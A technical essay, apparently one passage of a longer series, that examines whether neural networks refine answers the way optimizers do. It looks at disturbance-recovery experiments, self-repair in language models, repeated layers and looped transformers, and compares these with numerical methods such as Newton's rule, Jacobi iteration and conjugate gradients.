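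A failure on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that a network has only learned answers. Where the failure begins may be more informative, because an optimizer should break down where its own procedure becomes unstable, while a fitted function could fail anywhere beyond its data. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a transformer that writes out each step of a regression as a new token, and so uses several forward passes. It proves that the trained model also works for inputs with a different spread, as long as their variance in every direction stays above a small minimum and safely below 2 divided by the step size. That upper limit is what we would expect of an optimizer, because it is where gradient descent itself begins to overshoot without settling.

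### Success on new questions and more loops

A reader of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argued that success on unfamiliar inputs is evidence of optimization. The reader cited a 2022 study by Garg and colleagues, in which a transformer learned from examples in its input about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The transformer was also fairly robust to changes in the inputs, so the reader concluded that it must be running something close to a general learning algorithm.

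The network may have been running a general algorithm, but a general algorithm need not work by improving a guess. A formula can directly give the line that best fits a set of points, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes it. That paper calls the evidence that training leads to gradient descent "still unclear". In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a small trained transformer was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size, though it seems too simple to carry out four steps. Such a network may be closer to the digit method than to Newton's rule.

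For looped networks, Xue and colleagues prove that performance on familiar inputs can hide which method a network has learned. In their regression model, suppose the inputs have a variance of either 1 or 3 in training and a variance of 2 in the test. With two rounds, the network that does best in training makes no errors on training problems, but for a variance of 2 its coefficients are off by a third. As a function of the variance v, its relative error is

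(1 − v)(3 − v) / 3

which is zero at exactly the two variances from training, much as the quadratic is exact at its three table entries. With four rounds the coefficients are off by one fifteenth, and with six by one sixty-third. The weights also get closer to those that perform gradient descent, even though performance in training was perfect all along. The proof covers only an idealized model with unlimited examples and an even number of rounds, but it shows how reusing the same weights can favor a general method over a fitted one.

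Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in looped transformers trained on sequences of symbols. Starting from the last symbol, the network had to go back to that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, move one position forward, and repeat this from the symbol there, for four jumps in total. In training, the visited positions always added up to an even number. Networks with about two loops reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on new sequences with an even sum, but accuracy on sequences with an odd sum kept improving up to about 44 loops.

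With more loops, these networks clearly handled a wider range of questions. But following jumps is staged processing. Each jump starts where the last one ended, and there is no provisional answer to improve. The regression model does have a provisional answer, but it always starts at zero, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the network would reach the same coefficients from a different starting point.

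## Third test: whether later layers correct a disturbance

Xue and colleagues' theorem leaves open what their network would do with a different provisional answer. One way to find out is to change the answer while the process is running. The third test changes the state at some step, lets the process finish, and compares two gaps:

remaining share = final gap / initial gap

The initial gap is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states right after the disturbance, and the final gap is the distance between the two results. The share of the error that remains is the final gap divided by the initial gap. A share of 0 means full recovery, 1 means the error persists at its original size, and anything above 1 means it has grown.

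Suppose Newton's rule for √2 has reached 1.4142 when someone replaces the guess with 5. The next four rounds give 2.7, 1.720, 1.441 and 1.4145, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the error this introduced. If someone adding 478 and 256 in columns forgets the first carry, the tens give 12 instead of 13, and the result is 724 instead of 734. The carry was worth 10 and the result is off by 10, so the share of the error that remains is 1.

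The outcome depends on what one changes, since overwriting the 2 in Newton's rule would lead to a different root. *Draft*, an unfinished post on measuring optimization, therefore proposes changing every part of the state in turn. Its example comes from the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off depending on their neighbors. A pattern called a glider gun repeatedly sends out small moving patterns called gliders. The experiment would be to flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and then do the same for each remaining cell. The post's author hadn't run it but expected most flips either to do no harm or to destroy the gun.

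### Gaussian elimination and iterative methods

In the exchange about the one-shot solver, Flint used this test to explain what such solvers lack. His example was *Gaussian elimination*, the school method for linear equations, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time. Take

4x + y = 6
x + 3y = 7

Subtracting a quarter of the first equation from the second leaves 2.75y = 5.5, so y = 2 and x = 1. If someone changes the 5.5 to 11 at this point, the method gives y = 4 and x = 0.5. No later step uses the original second equation, so the error stays.

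The *Jacobi method* solves each equation for one unknown and repeats both instructions, each time using the previous values of x and y:

x ← (6 − y)/4
y ← (7 − x)/3

If someone overwrites y with 4 after the method has reached (1, 2), the next states are (0.5, 2), (1, 2.17), (0.96, 2) and (1, 2.01). The error shrinks by a factor of 12 every two rounds. The method recovers because each round uses the original equations.

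Flint conceded that his definition departs from ordinary usage here, but he also argued that such methods are rare in practice. He wrote that people would most likely solve linear equations with the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which is iterative, because elimination is so unstable.

This is wrong for ordinary systems of equations. The standard method for systems of moderate size is elimination with row swaps, which keep rounding errors small in nearly all cases. The general solver in NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses this method. Iterative methods matter most for very large systems in which most coefficients are zero.

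The SVD is also a poor example of recovery. The usual routines repeatedly rotate a working copy of the matrix until only the *singular values*, the numbers being computed, remain on its diagonal. A rotation never changes the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. If a flipped bit changes this sum, no later rotation can restore it, and the routine converges to the singular values of a different matrix. Much like a residual stream, the working copy contains both the input and the provisional answer. To recover from a disturbance, an iterative process therefore also needs an undamaged copy of its input.

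### An optimizer that doesn't recover

Even that isn't always enough. The *conjugate gradient method* is the most widely used iterative method for large systems with mostly zero coefficients, according to Agullo, Cools and colleagues (2020), in *On soft errors in the Conjugate Gradient method*, provided the matrix of coefficients is symmetric and positive definite. The matrix of the two equations above is both, so solving them is the same as minimizing

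2x² + xy + 1.5y² − 6x − 7y

This function has its lowest value, −10, at (1, 2). The conjugate gradient method is clearly an optimizer, and it finds that point from any starting guess.

Besides the guess, the method stores a search direction and the *residual*, the difference between the two sides of each equation. In each round it moves the guess along the search direction and updates the stored residual by the amount this move should change it, without recomputing the residual from the new guess. Starting from (0, 0), the guess moves to about (1.36, 1.59) in the first round and to exactly (1, 2) in the second.

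Suppose someone adds 5 to x between the two rounds. The stored residual doesn't change, so the second round makes the same move as before and ends at (6, 2). The stored residual is then zero, and the method stops. The function's value at (6, 2) is 40, worse than the 0 at the starting guess. The remaining share of the disturbance is 1, as in column addition. A process can therefore reach the right answer from every starting guess and still not recover from a change along the way.

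An error in the search direction does less harm, because the method then changes the guess and the residual along the same wrong direction, so the two still agree. This may be why papers disagree about how well the method tolerates errors. Schöll, Braun and colleagues, in *Efficient On-Line Fault-Tolerance for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method*, say that iterative methods, including a version of this one, are inherently robust to temporary hardware errors, while direct methods are not. *TwinCG* (2016) calls conjugate gradients in general very unstable under such errors. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) calls the method "not naturally self-stabilizing", in contrast to Jacobi's.

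That term comes from Edsger Dijkstra's 1974 work on distributed computing. Sao and Vuduc (2013), in *Self-stabilizing iterative solvers*, define a self-stabilizing system as one that reaches a valid state within a finite number of steps from any state. They made the conjugate gradient method self-stabilizing by adding a periodic correction step. *Resiliency in Numerical Algorithm Design for Extreme Scale Simulations* (2020) explains that this step recomputes quantities such as the residual, rather than looking for errors and repairing them. In the example above, recomputing the residual at (6, 2) would give −20 and −5, and the method could restart from that point and reach (1, 2) in two more rounds.

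Sao and Vuduc prove that their version converges despite faults if the correction runs often enough and a small part of the computation is guaranteed to be reliable. Without faults, it does the same as the original apart from rounding. Both versions minimize the same function, but only theirs passes the test. Passing therefore can't be necessary for optimization unless the original method doesn't count as optimization.

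### Recovery without optimization

Passing this test isn't sufficient to show optimization either. Suppose a program repeatedly computes 478 + 256 and writes the result to a register. If someone overwrites the register, the next round restores 734, whatever the new value was. The remaining share of the disturbance is 0 after one round, which is better than Newton's rule can do.

Requiring the process to read the disturbed value would exclude this loop, which never does so, but error-correcting memory would still meet the requirement. The simplest scheme stores a 1 as 111. If a fault changes this to 101, a majority vote among the three bits restores 111. Agullo and colleagues describe *triple modular redundancy*, which applies the same idea to whole computations by running each one three times and keeping the result that occurs at least twice. Three people adding 478 and 256 in this way would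 still get 734 if one of them forgot a carry.

Such schemes preserve a value without improving it, so a number that was wrong when it was stored stays wrong. The remaining share can't distinguish preserving a value from improving it, because it compares the disturbed run with the undisturbed one, not with the correct answer.

### Nagel and the marble

Philosophers had a similar dispute about goals. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel argued that one can define goal-directed behavior without mentioning intentions. On his account, a system is directed toward a state if changes in some of its parts compensate for disturbances, so that the state persists or returns. For example, when it gets colder outside, the blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver, which keeps body temperature steady.

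The objection was that a marble in a bowl would qualify too, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side, yet few people would call the bottom its goal. Nagel replied, most fully in his 1977 lectures *Teleology Revisited*, that the variables involved must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't fix the value of the other. The marble fails this condition because its displacement fixes the force that pulls it back. Body temperature and shivering meet it, since people with a fever can shiver even when they are already too warm.

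By this standard, Newton's rule resembles the marble, because the current guess and the problem together determine the next correction. A layer's correction F_l(h_l) is likewise determined by the vectors it receives. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system. Nagel's condition also depends on how one divides up the system. A thermostat's heater may be off in a cold room if a wire is broken, but once the description includes working wires, the temperature determines whether the heater is on. Similarly, two layers count as independent if we allow a researcher to delete one and keep the other, as most experiments on recovery in networks do.

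### Rival explanations for recovery in a network

Suppose a layer normally adds 3 to the score of the right token, which ends up at 10. A researcher deletes the layer, and the score ends up at 9 instead of 7. At least four things could have happened:

- *Active correction.* A later layer computes its contribution from the remaining error and adds 2 more than usual.
- *Redundant parts.* A backup does the missing layer's job because nothing else has done it.
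- *Later overwriting.* A later layer normally removes 2 of the 3 points, and now there is nothing to remove.
- *Rescaling.* Before the output, the network scales its last vector to a standard size. The deletion makes the vector shorter, so the scaling enlarges what is left.

If the researcher adds a vector instead of deleting a layer, a fifth possibility is that the vector points in a direction that no later layer uses. The output then stays the same even though the disturbance is still there. Only active correction of the disturbance resembles Newton's rule.

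*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show how two of these explanations can look alike. An early part outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later part adds f to give x + f. The paper gives one rule for f that erases and one that acts as a backup. The table compares these two rules with one that corrects, for u = 5.

| What the later part adds | Result if intact (x = 5) | If deleted (x = 0) | If disturbed (x = 3) |
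|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: −x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Correction: u − x | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Deleting x leaves the result unchanged under all three rules, so experiments that only delete parts can't distinguish a backup from a correction. Changing x to 3 reveals the backup, because the backup adds the full 5 when only 2 is missing.

### What happens when researchers delete parts

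McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer's score. The late *MLPs*, the parts of the layers that process each token separately, normally lower the top token's score, but they lowered it less after the replacement. When the replaced layer was around the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

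So both redundancy and weaker overwriting contributed, in proportions that changed with depth. The response was most predictable after changes to layer 23 of 32, when almost all of it came from the MLPs that normally lower the score. Training can't have directly taught the model to cope with deletions, because its developers didn't use *dropout*, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

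Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several models and tested them on general text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as repair. They found repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes disabling a useful head improved the prediction.

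The clearest case of rescaling is the last layer of the Pythia models. No attention head or MLP comes after the heads in this layer, yet Rushing and Nanda still measured repair there. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and disabling the head makes the vector about 2 percent shorter. The final scaling then multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02, which gives 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider this figure rough.

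They also traced part of the repair to a few neurons that remove what earlier parts of the network added. If a head adds 1 to a score and such a neuron takes away 0.7, disabling the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found something similar in GPT-2 Small on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Two heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 39 percent of the repair, while backup heads worked in a different way.

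Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding the effect of rescaling, they warned that much apparent repair could be a side effect of putting a model into states that no input would produce. But one of their experiments supports active correction. They added varying amounts of a head's output to the vector that the same head reads. Some heads contributed less in proportion to the amount added, as expected if a head supplies only what is still missing. Other heads contributed more, which is the opposite of correction. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. For instance, heads that copy earlier patterns in the text didn't seem to undergo repair at all.

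### Layers that reverse the previous layer

A response can sometimes be observed without introducing a disturbance. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighboring layers during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, the cosine between the two was negative, averaging about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. With this many dimensions, a cosine of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way.

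The effect is absent at the start of training. In OLMo 7B, it began to appear between 5 and 21 percent of the way through training. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show it.

In further experiments, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, and the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. This rules out both a simple backup, which wouldn't respond gradually, and the possibility that the change has no effect on later layers. The researchers interpret the process as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes unsuitable ones.

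But proportional opposition fits the erasure rule as well as it fits the correction rule. A layer that always removes a fifth of what the previous layer wrote would shrink accurate information as much as errors. To confirm that layers correct errors, one would have to show that the removed content would have made the prediction worse. The negative cosine would also fit a process that overshoots and then partly reverses, but it doesn't look like gradient descent with small steps, where consecutive corrections point in nearly the same direction.

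### Pushing the residual stream

Researchers can vary the size of a disturbance by adding different vectors to the residual stream, but some measures of recovery are misleading. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector at one layer and tracked the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams. The similarity returned toward 1 over later layers, which could happen even if nothing removed the disturbance. For example, if the undisturbed state is (10, 0) and the disturbed state is (10, 10), their cosine similarity is 0.71. If later layers add (90, 0) to both, it rises to 0.995, although the states are as far apart as before.

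The paper's other measurement avoids this problem. It tracks how much of the injected vector remains in the difference between the two runs. In the example, that amount is always 10. In the network, it decayed exponentially, so later layers did cancel the disturbance. The paper uses this to help explain why injections in late layers fail to influence the output. But fewer layers remain to cancel a late injection, so cancellation alone can't explain why late injections would affect the output less than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for computing faults. Later layers reduce the effect of faults in early and middle layers, while faults in the final layers affect the output directly.

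*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotated the part of the vector most closely related to the prediction, in ten models, about an eighth of the way through each model's layers. On one set of prompts, the rotation averaged 101.7 degrees at that layer, and later layers partly undid it. On a more diverse set, the largest deviation remaining near the output was about 30 degrees, in GPT-OSS 120B. That recovery is substantial, but the angle has the same limitation as the cosine, because it also shrinks if later layers add a large vector in the original direction.

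In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the edges of a basin of attraction. They used the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". After the first layer, they moved the last word's vector in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. In untrained networks it changed almost evenly throughout. Those networks also have normalization, so normalization alone can't explain the flat stretches. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

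Newton's rule behaves the same way, since its result jumps from √2 to −√2 when the starting guess passes 0. But a single threshold that outputs 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones also has two flat stretches with a jump between them, even though it doesn't improve anything. Also, the mixed vector represents a word of the prompt, so the experiment changes the question and not just a provisional answer.

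*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether these flat stretches come from a mechanism that removes noise. Many researchers believe that models store more features than their vectors have dimensions, so features overlap and interfere with one another. Theory predicts that a network that computes with such features has to suppress the interference while letting real features through. Such a network should therefore respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over two.

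They rotated the vector at layer 2 toward directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, keeping its length constant so that rescaling couldn't account for the result. They then measured how far they could rotate it before the state near the end changed by more than a set amount. Their measure is an exponent p, which is 2 if dividing the rotation between directions makes no difference. It was about 2.3 for concept directions in six models and about 2 for random directions. For two equally sensitive directions, a value of 2.3 means that the vector has to rotate only about 5 percent further toward an even mixture than toward either direction alone to cause the same change.

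The difference is small but has the predicted sign, and it doesn't appear with random directions. It suggests error correction like that in digital electronics, where a circuit treats a slightly low voltage as a full 1. Such a circuit removes small errors without comparing its result to a goal, so this kind of recovery would be closer to error-correcting memory than to Newton's rule.

### Disturbing the answer but not the question

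Another way to disturb a network is to corrupt its prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation, although they had only seen clean sequences in training. Disabling half or even all of the attention heads in a single layer made little difference on average, so the recovery doesn't depend on a repair mechanism in one layer. The input is redundant, because the intact numbers usually determine what comes next. When models were trained on corrupted sequences, their accuracy fell to 50 percent only once 90 percent of the numbers were corrupted, compared with 40 percent for models trained on clean sequences.

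Looped networks with input injection allow a cleaner test, since one can replace the entire state and leave the input intact. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) did this with maze-solving networks, replacing the state after 50 rounds with one from a different maze. The networks with input injection still solved the original maze with nearly perfect accuracy, while those without it failed. The latter would be expected to fail whether or not they refine an answer, because the swap also replaced their only information about the original maze.

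Random noise added after the first round also ruined the networks without injection but only slightly slowed the others. The networks with injection therefore have a large basin of attraction and pass the test better than any ordinary language model has so far. But they might recover by starting over, which would lose only one round of work. A network that refines its answer should recover sooner from a small disturbance than from a large one. Newton's rule, for example, needs two rounds to get within 0.00001 of √2 from a guess of 1.5, and five from a guess of 5.

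## Fourth test: whether more steps give a better answer

The maze networks could recover from a swapped state because they still had rounds left to run. The fourth test changes only the number of steps. If a process improves its answer, running it for longer should give a better one, until the answer can't be improved any further.

Newton's method for approximating √2 passes this test. Starting from 1, it is off by about 0.09 after one step, 0.002 after two and 0.000002 after three. Column addition fails because there are no more steps after the last digit. Neural networks are harder to test because most of them also have no step after the last layer, and those that can run more steps are often trained for one particular number of steps.

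### Anytime and contract algorithms

Computer scientists call a method like Newton's rule an *anytime algorithm*. A user can stop it after any round and take the current guess, which tends to be better the longer the method has run. A *contract algorithm* also gives better answers with more time, but its running time must be set before it starts.

For example, suppose a program estimates the area under the curve x² between 0 and 1, which is exactly 1/3. It divides the range into strips of equal width, multiplies each strip's width by the curve's height at the strip's middle, and adds up the results from left to right. With 10 strips it gets 0.3325, and with 100 strips 0.333325. But if someone stops the 100-strip run halfway, the total is about 0.0417, which is the area under the left half of the curve. If the program instead kept adding strips to the right of 1, the total would rise above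 1/3 and keep rising.

You can turn a contract algorithm into an anytime algorithm by running it for one second, then starting over and running it for two, then four, and so on, keeping the latest finished result. After the first run ends, the latest finished run has always had more than a quarter of the total time. The answers therefore get better with more time, although no run uses the result of an earlier one. This means a process can pass the fourth test without refining anything.

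### Settling, improving and being right

As a process continues, its state may settle, its answer may improve, and its answer may be right, but these are separate properties. For example, power iteration without rescaling turns the vector (1, 2) into (2, 2), then (4, 2), then (8, 2). The answer is the vector's direction, which gets closer to the right one in every round, but the vector itself keeps growing. Repeatedly applying the denoising layer of Smart and colleagues to its own output makes the state settle but the answer worse.

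An answer can also be right for a while and then go wrong, which researchers call *overthinking*. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes the round in which a looped network's answer first becomes correct from the round after which it stays correct. For some tasks, the network should not settle on one answer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) studies networks that have to keep advancing a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. More rounds then compute a later state of the grid instead of improving the answer for an earlier one.

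The number e, about 2.71828, shows that a process can have all three properties without searching for anything. It is the sum

1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …

A program can compute the terms by starting with 1 and dividing the latest term by 1, then by 2, then by 3, and so on. The partial sums are 1, 2, 2.5, 2.667 and 2.708. Every term is positive, so every partial sum is closer to e than the one before it, and after ten terms the error is about 0.0000003. Someone can stop the program at any point and use the latest sum as an estimate of e.

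But the program never compares one sum with another, and the next term doesn't depend on the current sum. If someone adds 2.5 to a partial sum, every later sum is also 2.5 too high. The series passes the fourth test and fails the third, because it accumulates an answer without correcting it. An answer can improve with more steps whether a process corrects it or only accumulates it.

A process may stop improving its answer because it has already found the best one. In the two-equation example, the conjugate gradient method finds the exact solution in its second round, so a third can't improve it. A lack of improvement from more steps therefore counts against refinement only if the answer could still have improved.

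### Repeating the layers of a trained model

An ordinary network with 32 layers has no layer 33. Researchers can use the lenses to read out a provisional answer early, but this tests only whether the process can be stopped, not whether more steps would improve the answer. To add steps, they usually repeat some of the middle layers. These layers then receive vectors they have already changed once, which never happened in training.

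In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) replaced a trained model's middle layers with copies of the one at the center. This hurt performance more than removing those layers did, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same job. However, the experiment replaced steps without adding any.

In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) added steps by looping layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They tried every block of consecutive layers, with a loop count of three, on WinoGrande, a task where the model has to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell below the usual 68.75 percent for every block, and for some it fell almost to the level of guessing.

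They then replaced the state after each repetition with the average of that state and all the earlier ones, including the one from the normal run. Averaging can keep a process from overshooting. For example, the rule s ← 12 − 2s has its fixed point at 4, but a state that starts at 5 moves further away each time, to 2, 8 and −4. If each round moves only halfway to the value the rule gives, the fixed point is still 4, but the state goes from 5 to 3.5, 4.25 and 3.875, getting closer each time.

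With averaging, repeating layers 10 to 13 raised the WinoGrande score to 69.53 percent. Lys and colleagues had picked these layers based on their score on the same test, so selection may explain part of the gain. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems, they reused those layers without selecting again, and accuracy rose from 25.02 to 26.00 percent, each with a stated error of about 1.2 points. Most other gains were also smaller than the stated errors, and Llama 3 8B got worse on several benchmarks. Adding random noise of the same size usually did slightly worse than repeating layers, which is modest evidence that the repetition itself helps.

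Results for Qwen3-8B are similar. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran nine of its 36 layers a second time. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, but neither gain was statistically significant. They note, citing Chen and colleagues, that plain repetition usually makes a model worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of the same model improved its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Accuracy collapsed for blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6. These results come from one model on one benchmark, as the paper notes.

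Repeating layers mostly made performance worse, though repeating a few middle blocks had no effect or helped slightly. The harm isn't strong evidence against refinement, because a layer may take a step that improves the answer once but is too large to take twice, as the denoising layer does. But the results count against the idea that a trained language model is an anytime algorithm that happens to stop at its last layer.

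### Models trained for different numbers of rounds

Looped networks don't have this problem, since they can run the same block again. But the test requires running the same weights for different numbers of rounds. If a model trained with six rounds beats another trained with three, that doesn't show that either model would improve with more rounds. Both could be contract algorithms that get worse with any other number of rounds, just as the program with 100 strips beats the one with 10 although neither would benefit from running longer. The theorem by Xue and colleagues also compares separate networks, using the best one for each of two, four and six rounds.

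*UpLoop* (2026), which adds loops to a trained language model through further training, reports both comparisons. A model trained with three rounds scored 58.07 on average. Running it for a fourth round raised the score to 58.55, while a model trained with four rounds from the start of this further training scored 58.70. Only the rise to 58.55 is relevant to the fourth test. It shows that the extra round helped a little even though the model had never been trained with it.

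In their main experiments, Sukthanker and Cameron also compared each looped model with a separately trained model that received the same data but had no loop. With 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model scored 48.3 percent on two math benchmarks and the unlooped model scored 44.2 percent. With 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped models had no significant advantage after any of the three kinds of further training used to turn the models into reasoning models.

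Even the small model's gain has more than one cause. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of space and never give an answer. Making the unlooped twin answer shortly before the limit raised its score from 44 to 54 percent. When both models followed this rule and had the same computing budget, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3 percent against 54.8. Part of the gain from more steps can therefore come from helping a model finish, not from making its finished answers more accurate.

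### Four looped models over 128 rounds

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for far more rounds than they were trained with. On 256 GSM8K problems, they measured how far the state after each layer in each round was from the state after the same layer in round 128.

| Model | Typical rounds in training | Original input in every round | State over 128 rounds |
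|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | yes | settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | yes | settles quickly |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | yes | settles quickly |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | no | keeps drifting |

This distance is zero at round 128 by definition, so only how it falls is informative. In the three models that settle, it became small early.

A model can settle in this sense while its layers keep changing the state. Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary Llama model later converted into a looped one, has six layers in its loop. Once it has settled, each round takes it through the same six states, and the layers' changes cancel out over the round. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the state before the loop's first layer is a fixed point of the whole round, each of the other layers in the loop has a fixed point of its own.

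The layers within a round also do different jobs. In Ouro, Parcae and the converted models, the amount of information gathered from other tokens varies from layer to layer much as it does in a comparable ordinary network or part of one, and this pattern repeats in every round. A looped network can therefore combine staged processing within each round with refinement across rounds.

Huginn shows some evidence of such refinement. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to multiple-choice science questions from its states. Their accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten rounds and then leveled off. This rise was not guaranteed, because the classifiers were scored against the correct answers rather than the model's final state.

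### Why some loops settle

Ouro lacks input injection, but it differs from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison can't show why it drifts. Blayney and colleagues therefore built 12-layer models with random weights and varied both the injection and the normalization steps, which rescale vectors inside the network. None of the models was stable without injection, and adding it stabilized most of them, but not those with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps.

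In one arrangement without injection, the direction of the state seemed to settle while its length grew without limit. Each round's contribution became too small, relative to the state, to turn it. The cosine ignores length, which also makes some measures of recovery misleading.

The experiment also shows that settling is weak evidence of improvement, because with input injection the state of an untrained network with random weights can settle just as a trained network's does. Logan found that a looped model's successive predictions became almost identical, but this doesn't show that they improved either.

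To explain the effect of injection, Blayney and colleagues write one round as

new state = A × old state + B × input + contribution of the layers

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly. Its *spectral radius* is the factor by which a typical vector eventually grows or shrinks each round when it is repeatedly multiplied by A. For the rule s ← s/2 + 3, the radius is 0.5. Without injection, the whole state carries over and the radius is 1. In Huginn and three converted models, the measured radii were between 0.24 and 0.52.

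These values are below 1, as the explanation requires, but the calculation leaves out the layers' contribution, which is most of what the network does. For example, if the layers added 0.7s to a carried-over s/2, the state would grow by 20 percent every round. Conversely, Flint's program carries over all of x and still converges, because its correction pulls x toward √2. Blayney and colleagues point out that the analysis also doesn't apply to Huginn, because Huginn rescales the running vector itself.

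### Beyond the trained number of rounds

When the models ran for more rounds than in training, the layers of the retrofitted Llama kept performing the same functions in every round, while the functions of Ouro's layers gradually changed. Blayney and colleagues connect this with the developers' findings that Ouro's performance fell beyond the four rounds it was trained on and that Huginn's stayed the same or improved.

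They tested the connection in versions of Parcae with 140 million parameters, replacing A with a single adjustable number. Training used eight rounds on average and never more than 16. With A set to 1, the state kept growing past 16 rounds, and perplexity rose. With A set to 0.25, perplexity stayed about the same up to 128 rounds. The smaller carry-over prevented the harm, but the additional rounds didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Stability is useful because it protects an answer the network has already reached, but passing the fourth test requires the answer to improve with more steps.

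On other tasks, extra rounds can also let a looped network handle larger problems. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained looped transformers to add binary numbers. The best stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, but others with the same design failed soon after the trained length. The accuracy figures use the best round, chosen using the correct answers, so they don't show that the network can stop at the right round on its own. Column addition also takes more steps for longer numbers, even though no step improves an earlier digit.

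### Training for one stopping point or for many

Whether a looped network behaves like a contract algorithm depends partly on its training. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five rounds and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25 percent in models trained the ordinary way, by tracing the error back through all five rounds, but by at most 2 percent when training traced it back through only the last two.

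This is probably because ordinary training can adjust all five rounds together, so that only the final state has to be right. The shortened version takes the state from the earlier rounds as given, so it trains the last two rounds to improve whatever state they receive. Applying such a round again should then do less harm.

Another method is to vary the number of rounds during training. Models trained with exactly five rounds made the best predictions at five rounds but much worse ones at other numbers. Models trained with a random number of rounds, averaging five, did well over the whole range but slightly worse than the first group at five. This is much like the choice between a contract algorithm and an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point but gives up some quality at the planned stopping point.

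Within the trained range, adding rounds can make answers much more accurate. Huang, Shi and colleagues varied the number of rounds that a model with 1.6 billion parameters used to process the prompt, but kept the number used to write the answer at five. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 6.2 percent with one round, 33.1 percent with two, 44.3 percent with three and 47.9 percent with five. The weights were the same in all four cases, so the model clearly passes this test. But passing doesn't show whether the network corrects its state or adds useful information in a set order, as the series for e does.

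### Running until nothing changes

Some recent models run until their state has almost stopped changing, rather than for a set number of rounds. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-million-parameter model of this kind on very hard Sudoku puzzles. If a run stops making progress toward a fixed point, the model takes smaller steps, much like the halfway steps in the example with 12 − 2s.

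The model solved 94.2 percent of the test puzzles and used more rounds on puzzles with more empty cells. When Movahedi and colleagues ran it far beyond its trained depth, accuracy first improved and then leveled off. A version with a different arrangement of normalization steps leveled off after about half as much computation, although its states settled to a similar degree. Both versions pass the fourth test, and the comparison shows again that a settled state doesn't indicate how good the answer is. The stopping rule has the same limitation, because it measures only how much the state changes, not whether the grid follows the rules of Sudoku.

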